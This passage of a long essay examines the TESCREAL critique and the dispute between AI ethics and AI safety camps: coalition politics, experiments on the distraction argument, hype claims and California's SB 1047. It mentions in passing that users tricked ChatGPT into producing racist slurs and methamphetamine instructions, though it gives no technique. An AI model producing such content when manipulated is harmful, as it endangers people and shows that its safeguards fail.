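Other scholars still use the lineage. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of anti-Blackness and AI safety, combines Gebru and Torres's history with the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter's work on who counts as fully human. It concludes that the utopia promised to all humanity leaves out Black and other marginalized people. That conclusion could be true even if Huxley had never joined a eugenics society, because it depends on who makes the plans and whom they consult.

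### Shared people and shifting membership

The claim that the movements share people has held up best, and nobody seriously disputes that these people knew, hired and funded one another. Besides Bostrom's many affiliations, Torres lists several connections in the newsletter piece *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropian movement. Yudkowsky hired Goertzel at the Singularity Institute. Goertzel got the term "AGI" from Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, a conference that helped DeepMind get its first funding from Thiel.

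The grouping is harder to defend when Torres extends it from the leaders to everyone else. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has objected that he has never met a cosmist, although the acronym makes him their ally. Torres could fairly reply that Habryka could have absorbed some cosmist ideas without meeting one. In the Truthdig essay, Torres compares the bundle to suburban sprawl, in which towns have grown together until nobody can see the borders. But a person can belong to one of these movements and have little to do with the others.

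Torres has also changed who counts as a TESCREAList. In June 2023 Torres defined a TESCREAList in one paragraph as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and in a later paragraph as anyone "linked to more than one" of them. The second definition is wide enough to include a LessWrong reader who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities and has no interest in space. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* Torres excludes such people by requiring a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that humans ought to create one or more posthuman species. Torres adds that Gebru may not share this interpretation.

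The new rule makes the group more coherent, but Torres also says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley meets it and that transhumanism is so common there that people don't bother to name it. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* thought this must be badly wrong, and guessed that 5 to 10 per cent of the area's adults, and under 20 per cent of tech employees, were transhumanists in Torres's sense. Neither Torres nor the reader had survey data. The reader's lower estimates are easier to believe, because many people work at large tech companies for the salary.

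### One picture of the future, or several

Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk, is the best-known reply to Torres, but it concedes a large point: Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions an outsider would find startling. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who agree on little, but whose shared belief in elections, free criticism of rulers and equal laws would stand out to a medieval peasant. A name for the shared assumptions is useful, just as "liberal democracy" is a useful name for what the two parties have in common.

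Brennan complains that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies. Gebru had made a similar point at the Truthdig event, saying that the ideologies behind the last four letters do not have to be transhumanist and that all seven share a utilitarian urge to maximize some quantity. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but added that one need not be a utilitarian to be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist.

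Torres's later test, whether a view calls for posthumans, sorts the letters like this:

| Ideology | Does the view itself call for posthumans? |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Yes, in the radical form Torres means. Milder versions seek only longer and healthier lives. |
| Extropianism | Yes |
| Singularitarianism | In Kurzweil's version. A person can also expect superhuman AI without wanting people to become posthuman. |
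| Cosmism | Yes |
| Rationalism | No, though several leading rationalists want them |
| Effective altruism | No, though some leading members want them |
| Longtermism | No, though Bostrom's influential version does |

Transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism belong together fairly naturally, and Torres's essay calls the last three variations on the first. Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism are in the bundle because of who led them and what those leaders hoped for. Historians can reasonably discuss all seven together on that basis, but it is a poor reason to assume that any given effective altruist shares hopes such as mind uploading.

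Torres plays down the disagreements even among people who do want posthumans. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* opens with an imaginary Silicon Valley party. One guest wants superintelligence to make humans immortal, and another doesn't mind if it replaces them. A third wants a halt until someone knows how to give it human values, and a fourth would accept it killing everyone on Earth if cosmic evolution required that. Torres calls these "relatively small variations" on a single vision. The differences are small at a high level of generality, but they include whether it is acceptable for everyone to die, and someone trying to prevent that has a practical reason to distinguish the third guest from the fourth.

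The acronym also leaves out effective accelerationism, an online movement that wanted AI built as fast as possible. It had become prominent by the time of the Truthdig event, where Gebru and Torres joked that they might need a clunkier word to include it. Extropianism had mostly died out, but Torres kept its letter because it had influenced what followed. The acronym therefore describes where the ideas came from better than it describes who holds them now.

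### Thought experiments and plans

Torres's case that the bundle is dangerous relies heavily on examples of the kind of moral arithmetic that the Current Affairs essay had attacked. The Truthdig essay adds Bostrom's calculation that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than a billion billion lives. Torres also cites Yudkowsky's argument that it would be better to torture one person for 50 years than to let an unimaginably large number of people each get an eyelash in the eye. Torres fears that people will act on such reasoning.

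Brennan replies that Torres is objecting to analytic moral philosophy, which is full of repellent cases because philosophers use them to find where principles and intuitions conflict. Bostrom's calculation resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else. Philosophers in the movement mostly treat that as a paradox to resolve. Concern about AI doesn't depend on such reasoning, since the people most worried generally expect advanced AI well before 2100 and think the danger is much higher than one in a billion. Open Philanthropy divides its money between present and future people, whereas anyone who took the arithmetic literally would spend it all on future people.

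Brennan is right about the torture case and the tiny probabilities, but also admits that effective altruists are unusual in acting on philosophical conclusions at all. They speak of "getting off the crazy train", meaning refusing to follow an argument all the way to an absurd or monstrous conclusion. Brennan concedes that nobody has a principled way to decide when to do this, so the movement's safety depends on its members' good sense. Bankman-Fried had none, and readers of *The TESCREAL Bungle* disagreed about effective altruism's role in his fraud. One thought he would never have committed so large a fraud without it. Another saw the ordinary overconfidence of a white-collar criminal and cited his reckless last investments, which made no sense even as cold calculation.

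Yudkowsky's views on enforcement are a better example for Torres because they were a proposal. In a 2023 article for Time, he argued that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, even at some risk of nuclear war. Asked how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent AGI, he answered that enough people should survive to rebuild the population, since that would leave a chance of "reaching the stars someday". Brennan points out that Yudkowsky had an international treaty in mind, that governments have weighed nuclear risk against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research but never explains how to enforce one. These points are fair, but Yudkowsky still gave reaching the stars as his reason, which is what Torres said such people care about.

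Brennan ends by attacking Torres's own politics, especially the calls to halt technological innovation and economic growth. Those pages, which point out that premature babies depend on machines, are worth reading for anyone considering Torres's programme, but they aren't relevant to whether the seven ideologies belong together.

### How far the ideas explain the race

Gebru and Torres say these ideologies drive the race to AGI, so they need to show more than a resemblance among them. The evidence is strong that the ideologies influenced the founding of the companies. Tallinn, Musk and Thiel all put money into DeepMind, and Musk, Altman and Thiel were among those who launched OpenAI five years later. If these people had cared only about money in 2010, they would have had safer investments to choose from. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* adds that the New York Times has called Altman a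 "product" of the effective altruist and rationalist communities, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic was an early effective altruist.

The technology and most of the later investment came from outside the TESCREAL bundle. Gebru herself said at the Truthdig event that Hinton, Bengio and the other deep learning researchers, whose methods the companies used, had not been part of the bundle. She described a merger between them and the people who were. By the mid-2020s, chief executives had strong commercial reasons to join the AI race even if they had no opinion about posthumans, and ideology explains less of the race each year.

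Torres has challenged "TESCREAL deniers", including the philosopher Seth Lazar, to explain the race to build AGI without mentioning all seven ideologies. Lazar dismissed the TESCREAL critique as polemic in 2026. The challenge is easier to meet than Torres thinks. Goertzel published his cosmist manifesto in the year DeepMind was founded, so a historian could leave it out and lose little. Even if a history had to mention all seven ideologies, they would not necessarily form a single worldview. A history of modern AI also has to mention video games, because they created the market for the chips, but gamers did not drive anyone to seek AGI.

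Torres partly accepts Lazar's charge of polemic. In the newsletter piece, Torres writes that calling the term abusive "isn't entirely inaccurate", since Torres and Gebru introduced it for people they regard as racist, sexist and dangerous. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* replied that this makes the description entirely accurate, and complained that Torres had sourced the history carefully but not the accusation. Another reader suggested "posthumanist" instead, because people could understand it without a glossary. Torres answered that academics already use that word for something different, and have applied it to Torres. Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while.

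The TESCREAL label's hostile purpose doesn't make the grouping false. The astrophysicist Adam Becker writes of an "ideology of technological salvation", and the media critic Douglas Rushkoff calls something very similar "The Mindset". Both describe a wish to escape human limits through technology that Torres would recognize, but neither name carries a claim of descent from eugenics. Their books are some evidence that Torres has noticed something real, and they show that critics can describe it without using a name that passes judgment on its members.

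### Testing a system with no defined task

In the abstract of their First Monday paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, Gebru and Torres first argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They then ask why so many researchers nevertheless treat AGI as an obvious goal, and offer the eugenics tradition as the explanation. Someone who thinks money and ambition explain it well enough can set aside the eugenics explanation and still accept the argument about safety testing.

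To test a product, an engineer has to know what it is for, where people will use it and what counts as failure. A company that sells software for transcribing doctors' notes can collect recordings in many accents, count the errors and decide which mistakes about drug doses are intolerable. But the developer of a system meant for any task can run thousands of tests and still know little about the next thing a customer will try. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out that the builders do not agree on what AGI is. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work" without naming any task. Gebru and Torres argue that size makes testing even harder, because developers are less likely to document or understand very large training sets.

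In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues make a closely related argument that leaves out the claim about eugenics. Their position paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. Its sixteen authors include Margaret Mitchell, who had signed the reply to the pause letter, and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had objected to the letter's use of her work. The paper describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, three of which concern testing.

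The first trap is an illusion of consensus, in which researchers use one word for different goals and so never argue about which goal is right. The second, underspecification, follows from the first, and the paper discusses it under the heading of bad science. If nobody has defined exactly what a system should do, no result can refute a claim about it, and a test may not measure what its name suggests. Researchers still dispute, for example, whether benchmarks of "language understanding" measure understanding. The third trap, "generality debt", is named after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. Developers incur it when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from handling many tasks to coping with data the model never saw in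 training, and note that the intended meaning is left unstated in most papers.

They recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue several at once, and let more disciplines and communities help choose them. They cite Gebru and Torres among the scholars who question the motives behind AGI, but their own reasoning about underspecification and generality debt doesn't depend on any claim about Huxley or the Extropians. Transhumanists and researchers who fear human extinction could both accept it.

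Gebru and Torres still state the engineering claim a little too strongly. People routinely test general things. A computer processor can run any program, and its maker checks it against a specification for each instruction. Human beings are general too, and states license them one occupation at a time. Regulators could likewise approve an AI model for reading X-rays but not for prescribing drugs, and evaluators can check any model for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. But no set of tests can certify a model as safe for every use, and companies that sell one model for everything invite customers to assume that somebody has done so. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build well-defined, narrower systems instead. Many safety researchers expect somebody to build general systems anyway, so they work on better partial tests and on ways to keep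 control when the tests miss something.

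## Why critics thought safety advocates unfit as allies, and the replies

Many safety researchers agree with Gebru and Torres that nobody knows how to test a general-purpose system properly, but Torres thought it would be a mistake for the two sides to campaign together on that point. In Justin Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Torres warned policymakers that "even the most extreme doomers are pro-AGI", and that they want it as soon as possible but worry that nobody is ready. If Torres is right, safety campaigners who call for a halt want time to build AGI properly, and people who never want it built should look for other allies.

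### From the history to the refusal

Torres reaches this conclusion through the history of the seven movements. Set out in order, the reasoning has four steps:

1. The people who founded AI safety and the leading AI companies wanted advanced AI to bring about a posthuman future.
2. The money and institutions they set up carry that aim forward.
3. The aim shapes what safety advocates demand today.
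4. A joint campaign with them would therefore serve that aim.

Torres has good evidence about the founders, and company leaders' statements keep adding to it. *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres's plea to journalists, cites Amodei's prediction that within three to eight years superintelligence could let people remake their biology and even upload their minds. But the critics go too far when they read the same hopes into every mention of existential risk. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that for TESCREALists, existential risk "is humans continuing to exist". He was referring to the second half of Bostrom's definition, about humanity's lost potential. Most people who use the term now mean extinction. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) define it that way and note that the debate about AI mostly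 concerns extinction. A campaigner can fear that AI will kill her children without accepting any claims about humanity's future in other galaxies.

It is harder to tell whether funding spreads the founders' aim. Metcalf said that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress, and asked how many other views this crowded out. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA who has studied the AI safety community, described computer science professors who used money from Bankman-Fried's fund to skip a semester's teaching and regarded it as an ordinary grant. She had also met people in effective altruist T-shirts and the like who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. Ahmed takes this as a sign that an ideology is spreading unnoticed. It is at least as good a sign that the funding fails to spread the ideology, since recipients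 often don't share the donors' beliefs.

Critics who use the history of AI safety ideas to dismiss the risk itself commit the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of where it came from. A trade union founded by communists can still be right that asbestos damages lungs. Similarly, nobody can learn from the archives of the Extropian mailing list whether people could control a superintelligent machine or whether a licensing law would work.

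Choosing an ally is different because it depends on predicting what somebody will do later. Members of that union could sensibly ask whether its leaders would call off a strike if the party told them to. Motives help answer such questions, but past conduct helps more. Häggström, who wants the two sides to unite, concedes that some of the record supports Torres. The heads of the three leading labs signed the extinction statement and kept racing. Until about 2022, talk of slowing AI down was largely taboo among safety people, who feared looking like Luddites. The money that safety-minded donors put into DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic is further evidence. This record is a good reason to be wary of funders and company founders, but not to distrust a volunteer who joined a campaign last year because a chatbot frightened her.

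The third step, from aims to demands, is the weakest. Someone who has no interest in posthumans but expects superintelligence to kill everyone within ten years would ask for the same halt as Yudkowsky. Brennan argues that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. People who think AI might cause extinction within 30 years worry about AI, and people who don't think so worry more about the climate, whatever their philosophy. The old aims are easier to see in safety advocates' other requests, such as public money for alignment research, which people who want superintelligence one day have an obvious reason to seek. But people who dread superintelligence and expect somebody to build it anyway also have reason to seek that money, so even this request is weak evidence of a motive.

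Häggström still thinks longtermist arguments are valid, but he no longer likes to use them in public. It seems roundabout to him to appeal to people who may live thousands of years from now when everyone alive could die within a few years. He suggests that other safety advocates play down longtermism too, to help bridge the gap with the ethicists. The advice is decent, but a suspicious ethicist could hear it as a plan to hide something. Ahmed said that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts in which effective altruists advised one another not to mention a project's ties to the movement. She compared this unfavourably with the disclosures people expect when the tobacco industry pays for research. Safety groups could answer her complaint by publishing their donors and affiliations, which would do them little harm if they have nothing to hide.

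Even if the first three steps held, the conclusion would depend on what the campaign was for. A ban on training larger models would delay the posthuman future, whatever its supporters privately hope for, while a joint appeal for alignment funding might bring that future closer. A joint campaign also lets each side benefit from the other's reputation, and Torres seems to object to this most. *The Media Is Failing Us* criticizes major outlets for continuing to give a platform to Bostrom and others from the movement. In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Torres described the publicity around one researcher's resignation from Anthropic as an apparently coordinated effort. Brennan had already answered such complaints by pointing out that all social movements raise money, seek out good speakers and coach people for interviews. That is true, but an ethicist may still decline to help with the publicity.

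### When a halt would end

A transhumanist and a labour organiser could both support a law against training models larger than today's. The transhumanist hopes to live for centuries and fears that a botched superintelligence would kill her first. The organiser represents call-centre workers and illustrators, and doesn't want companies to build AI that replaces them. They can lobby the same legislators for the same text, and for now their reasons make no practical difference.

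Three years later, a lab announces a proof that its new system will always do what its operators intend. The transhumanist wants the halt lifted immediately. The organiser thinks the proof makes things worse, because the operators intend to replace his members and now have a reliable machine for doing it. He would lift the halt only if the people affected had agreed to it through a vote or a negotiation. Another campaigner in the coalition thinks nobody should ever build such a machine and would make the halt permanent.

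| What would end the halt | A lab proves its system safe, but nobody has asked the public | The public votes to go ahead, but nobody has proved the system safe |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety | Lift it | Keep it |
| Democratic consent | Keep it | Lift it |
| Nothing | Keep it | Keep it |

Torres seems closest to the bottom row, since Brennan reports that the moratorium Torres wants might be permanent. Torres also believes that a superintelligence "aligned" with its makers' values would almost certainly end our species, much as a misaligned one would. Anyone who believes this will not be reassured by a proof of safety, and will see an ally who is waiting for one as an opponent who would still support building superintelligence later.

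The organiser has less reason to refuse. He and the transhumanist disagree in both columns, but a law could require both proof and consent, giving each of them the protection they wanted. The permanent opponent could support it too, as better than no halt at all. But if the law lets a panel of alignment experts decide when to resume, the organiser loses from the outset. The 2023 pause letter leaned that way, since it left the labs and outside experts to define "safe" and gave the public no vote. An ethicist who worries about this should negotiate how the halt ends before signing anything. She should also expect some allies to leave, perhaps with their money, when a lab produces a convincing proof. By then the halt would have given the organiser three extra years to recruit members and negotiate with employers.

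### Doomers, accelerationists and the same future

Häggström describes AI politics as a triangle of ethics, safety and accelerationism, the view that caution and regulation are the main threat to a better future. Any two camps can team up against the third, and people have proposed all three pairings. At a public debate in June 2023, Yann LeCun, an accelerationist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Häggström counts as an ethicist, argued against Bengio and Tegmark that AI posed no existential risk. Häggström wants ethics and safety to unite against the accelerationists, since both urge caution. Torres groups safety with accelerationism, against ethics. Häggström used to find this grouping absurd, but says reading Torres helped him understand it a bit better.

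Torres defends the grouping partly by examining the word "humanity". Many longtermists use it to mean both *Homo sapiens* and our descendants, who might be digital. By that definition, our species could disappear without human extinction, as long as it left machines or enhanced successors behind. Torres therefore calls these people "pro-extinctionists" and warns that the public misunderstands them when they promise to prevent extinction. The warning is useful, because when a safety advocate says that humanity must survive, a prospective ally can fairly ask whether this includes the people now alive and their ordinary biological grandchildren.

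People who share hopes for the distant future can still disagree about what should happen in the next ten years. No legislator could satisfy both Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped, and Andreessen, who thinks delaying it would lead to deaths.

How useful safety advocates are as allies also depends on how hard they think alignment is. An advocate who expects a solution next year will want a short halt and may then join the race, as Torres predicts. But if she thinks the problem may take several generations, she will in practice oppose superintelligence for the rest of her life. Even though she might call herself a transhumanist, she would be a more dependable ally than a sceptic who thinks the machines are harmless.

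### Distraction

According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction takes attention, money and lawmakers' time away from the harms AI does now. Its best-known statement is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The essay *Big bang, low bar* points out that the editorial called stories about existential risk fearmongering and contrasted them with "actual risks". Ahmed made a more practical version of the argument to Hendrix, saying that the safety movement's "manufactured urgency" could lead lawmakers to spend years preventing something that might never have happened, while they put off problems for which people had already proposed testable solutions.

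Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethicists. He also questioned the argument's assumption that the public has a fixed amount of concern for AI's effects on society, so that more for safety means less for ethics. Alarm about extinction might also make people take the whole subject more seriously, and enough of that concern could spill over to leave ethics better off. He cited a review by Erich Grunewald, which found that several measures of attention and funding for AI ethics mostly rose after the two open letters of spring 2023. As Häggström admitted, many other things could explain the rise. The obvious one is ChatGPT, which made people think about AI in general.

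Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, avoided that problem by running experiments. The two political scientists conducted three online studies between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. Other groups read about AI's immediate dangers or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

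Participants in the first study then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter, and those in the third rated all three. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale.

| What participants rated | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
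| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. Only three results in the table remain significant after a correction for this: both increases in the top row and the 0.18 below them. So the existential headlines made people more worried about existential harm, and may have made them slightly more worried about immediate harm too.

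The drop of 0.42 is the only result that favours the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants in that study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make the public stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence against Ahmed's version of the argument, because even if readers can worry about two things at once, a Senate committee has limited hearing days and a foundation has a fixed budget. Five headlines read in one sitting are also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

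Swoboda and colleagues look at institutions instead. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, makes technology executives more dominant, leads companies to steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. Their second premise is that these effects distract from present harm. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anybody.

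Swoboda and colleagues think most steps in the distraction argument fail, and conclude that it is "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they see ChatGPT as a simpler explanation than warnings about catastrophic risk. Executives were prominent in policy debates long before anyone mentioned rogue AI, and those in the tobacco and energy industries usually played risks down. Companies still react to present harms that embarrass them, as Google did when it took an image generator offline for producing historically inaccurate and biased pictures. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models.

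One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so a critic may want to check the examples, which are accurate but selective. Newsom's veto shows that one politician put present harms first, but a single case can't establish how politicians generally behave. The authors also grant that Britain's 2023 AI safety summit concentrated on existential risk. They excuse this by saying that climate summits don't spend much time on habitat loss either, but the ethicists were worried about exactly this kind of competition for limited space on an agenda. The authors accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing prejudice from training data, for instance, might do nothing about a machine that escapes control. The distraction argument is therefore most plausible for particular budgets and agendas, and has little support as a claim about public concern.

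### Hype

Critics also argue that people who warn of extinction are in effect advertising for AI companies, and some people who want the two sides to cooperate partly agree. In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), Luke Thorburn and co-authors write that such warnings can tilt regulation in the companies' favour, make their jobs sound important to recruits, and persuade investors that AI will be extremely powerful. Academics and charities can therefore help the companies without meaning to. Thorburn and his co-authors report that some ethicists would be more willing to cooperate if safety advocates admitted that the warnings benefit companies, whether or not the risk is real. Admitting this seems a small concession for safety advocates to make.

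Critics still make this charge. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, points to Musk's company SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026 partly by claiming that superhuman AI was close. She calls this speculative hype based on cult-like beliefs. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, argues that warnings of a rogue AI apocalypse conceal the "reactionary aims" of the industrialists behind them. She is also suspicious of warnings from former employees who present themselves as whistleblowers.

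In Maréchal's example, though, SpaceX's investors were promised a machine that would solve humanity's problems, and a company can make that promise without mentioning that the machine might kill people. Swoboda and colleagues add that stoking fear is risky for a company, because frightened voters and politicians may want more regulation now. An executive may well gain from speaking vaguely of danger while asking for light rules, but a campaigner who wants the company's next model banned is threatening its revenue, even if both call the technology powerful.

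The word "hype" also implies exaggeration. If AI is as powerful as the companies claim, saying so may still serve their interests, but it isn't hype. The strength of the charge therefore depends on what the systems can do, and safety advocates have a serious complaint of their own on that point.

### What the safety side holds against the ethicists

Thorburn and co-authors give each side's grievances similar space. Safety advocates complain that ethicists have called their worries a fetish, a religion and alarmism, usually without a sound argument that the risk isn't real. Some say the subject is taboo, and that anyone who raises it can expect mockery and trouble finding work. They also consider the TESCREAL acronym an attack on their integrity. The ethicists can reply that they have suffered worse. Some lost their jobs for raising concerns, often at companies that now spend heavily on alignment,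 and safety advocates have dismissed their work as stupid or as a squabble over status.

Häggström's most specific complaint is that Gebru and Torres quoted Hinton selectively in their First Monday paper. Hinton told Rolling Stone that digital intelligence might replace humans, and that he considered this a more serious threat than biased AI. In the same sentence he said that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently", but Gebru and Torres left that part out. The cut makes Hinton look indifferent to problems he had called urgent. Häggström cannot know that it was malicious, as he claims, but it was unfair. He also calls the paper's long search for links to discredited ideas "grievance archaeology". That is too dismissive, because the links can matter to somebody choosing an ally.

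Häggström then speculates about ethicists' psychology himself, and says openly that he is doing so. He thinks they rarely offer good arguments against existential risk, so he looks for psychological reasons why they reject it. They may have made so many jokes about the Terminator films that they have come to believe them. Those who see society as a struggle between privileged and marginalized groups may also find it hard to imagine a disaster that kills everyone equally. Theories like these don't help establish whether the risk is real, and an ethicist could answer with an equally neat one, which Thorburn and co-authors also record: rich and powerful people worry about extinction because it is the only AI harm likely to reach them.

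Other complaints come from differences in manners and method. At ethics conferences, some safety researchers bluntly asked people why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. This may be normal among rationalists, but the ethicists felt interrogated. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also describes a "scoping argument" against the ethicists, that their recommendations may not be tractable. This complaint is milder than the one about distraction, and ethicists can answer it by writing more specific proposals.

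Safety advocates' most important complaint is that people deny what AI can do. They were frustrated to hear language models called "spicy autocorrect" by people who didn't consider what such models might become. Bender still defends a version of that view. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she calls AI a parlour trick and writes that chatbots are "only manipulating linguistic form". She compares them to ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Bender thinks today's chatbots sell because of the same illusion, known as the ELIZA effect.

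Results in 2026 made the view that these systems only repeat text outdated. AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, and proof-checking software verified several of the proofs. The ELIZA effect can explain why a lonely user is impressed by a chatbot, but it can't explain why a proof passes a software check. Bender may still be right that nobody should imagine a person inside the machine. But writing a formal proof also consists of manipulating symbols, so we can no longer infer much about what a system can't do from the fact that it only manipulates form.

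Most of Bender's case against the industry does not depend on this premise, and ethicists could accept that the machines are powerful while keeping nearly all of their demands. Underpaid data workers have the same grievance however capable the models are. Bender also cites a review of computer vision papers and related patents, which found that 88 per cent of them involved data about people, often for use in surveillance. She also points to Albania, whose prime minister announced in 2025 that a chatbot would serve as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders. Even if the chatbot were brilliant, it would be hard to say who should answer for its bad decisions. More capable systems make some of these problems worse, because they can be used to watch more people and replace more workers.

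### The case for a shared battle

An essay on the effective altruists' forum, written soon after GPT-4 came out, argued that the dispute over AI's capabilities should not matter politically. Its author reasoned that every serious harm from AI, whether a biased benefits system or a rogue superintelligence, comes from a few companies with the power to take risks with other people's lives. If the models are stochastic parrots, the companies are using talk of AGI to excuse the damage they do now, and if the models are close to superintelligence, the companies are risking everyone's survival. Either way the remedy is to curb the companies, so the essay called this a shared battle.

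The author wanted a political coalition, not a merger. The two groups could keep their separate research and their low opinions of each other while working together on limits on computing power, competition law, liability and copyright suits. The author argued that each side would gain from the other. In the author's view, ethicists had been right that the main problem was unaccountable corporate power, and had been better at deflating hype, while safety advocates could bring urgency and had thought harder about stopping dangerous research at its source. In the author's own field, solar geoengineering (the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), much smaller coalitions had held the technology back for at least a decade.

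Several readers were unconvinced. One expected the partners to water down each other's goals, and feared that safety advocates would stop saying true things that sounded weird to their new allies. Another argued that it matters a great deal whether the models are only parrots. Weak models would do less harm, so their benefits might outweigh it, just as wind farms can be worth building although they kill some birds. The author replied that the essay was for people who already thought the risks too high. That is a fair answer for a campaign, but the coalition could split if one side came to think the benefits were worth the risks.

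The forum essay is a better offer to ethicists than the one Häggström ends with, which quotes the blogger Scott Alexander. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Alexander wrote that people who want less racist AI and people who don't want robots to kill them should get on the same side immediately. Users had already tricked ChatGPT into producing racist slurs and instructions for making methamphetamine. Alexander concluded that AI companies could not control their own systems, and that nobody would get what they wanted until somebody solved that problem.

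This treats racism in AI as another engineering failure. Gebru and Bender had argued for years that companies choose what data to collect, whom to pay and what to release, and better control of AI would leave those choices with the same companies. The forum essay accepts that point and makes the companies' power the main target. That demands more of the safety movement, which would have to campaign against firms that its own donors had helped to fund and that employed some of its members. Three years later, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argued that safety advocates had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition, and that hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, would attract a limited number of people.

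## Joint campaigns on laws and public statements, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, AI safety advocates campaigned on particular laws with unions, feminists, civil rights groups and parents' organisations. Such alliances require little commitment, because an organisation can sign a letter or endorse a bill without sharing a budget, a platform or a theory of what AI is.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and guard against disasters such as a cyberattack on vital infrastructure. The bill also provided for a public computing cluster so that people outside the big companies could help develop AI.

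The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed three sponsors. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group behind the 2023 extinction statement. The others were Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power, and Encode Justice, which Fortune (2024) described as a youth movement for "safe and equitable AI".

Hinton and Bengio backed the bill, and so did organisations with no stake in theories of superintelligence. *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) lists the service workers' union SEIU, which has nearly two million members, and the Latino Community Foundation among these supporters. The screen actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also wrote to Governor Newsom, and many of its members feared losing their livelihoods to AI. The National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over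 a California AI bill* reports that the organisation and more than 120 actors and producers also sent letters.

The opponents were just as mixed. They included Andreessen, the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, the progressive congressman Ro Khanna and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, while Musk and the unions supported the bill. The state's chamber of commerce quoted the Democratic congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's complaint that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs (CalChamber, 2024). A business lobby was using the distraction argument to try to stop a regulation. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters by criticizing effective altruism. The companies clearly found the ethicists' arguments useful, though ethicists can't control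 who uses them.

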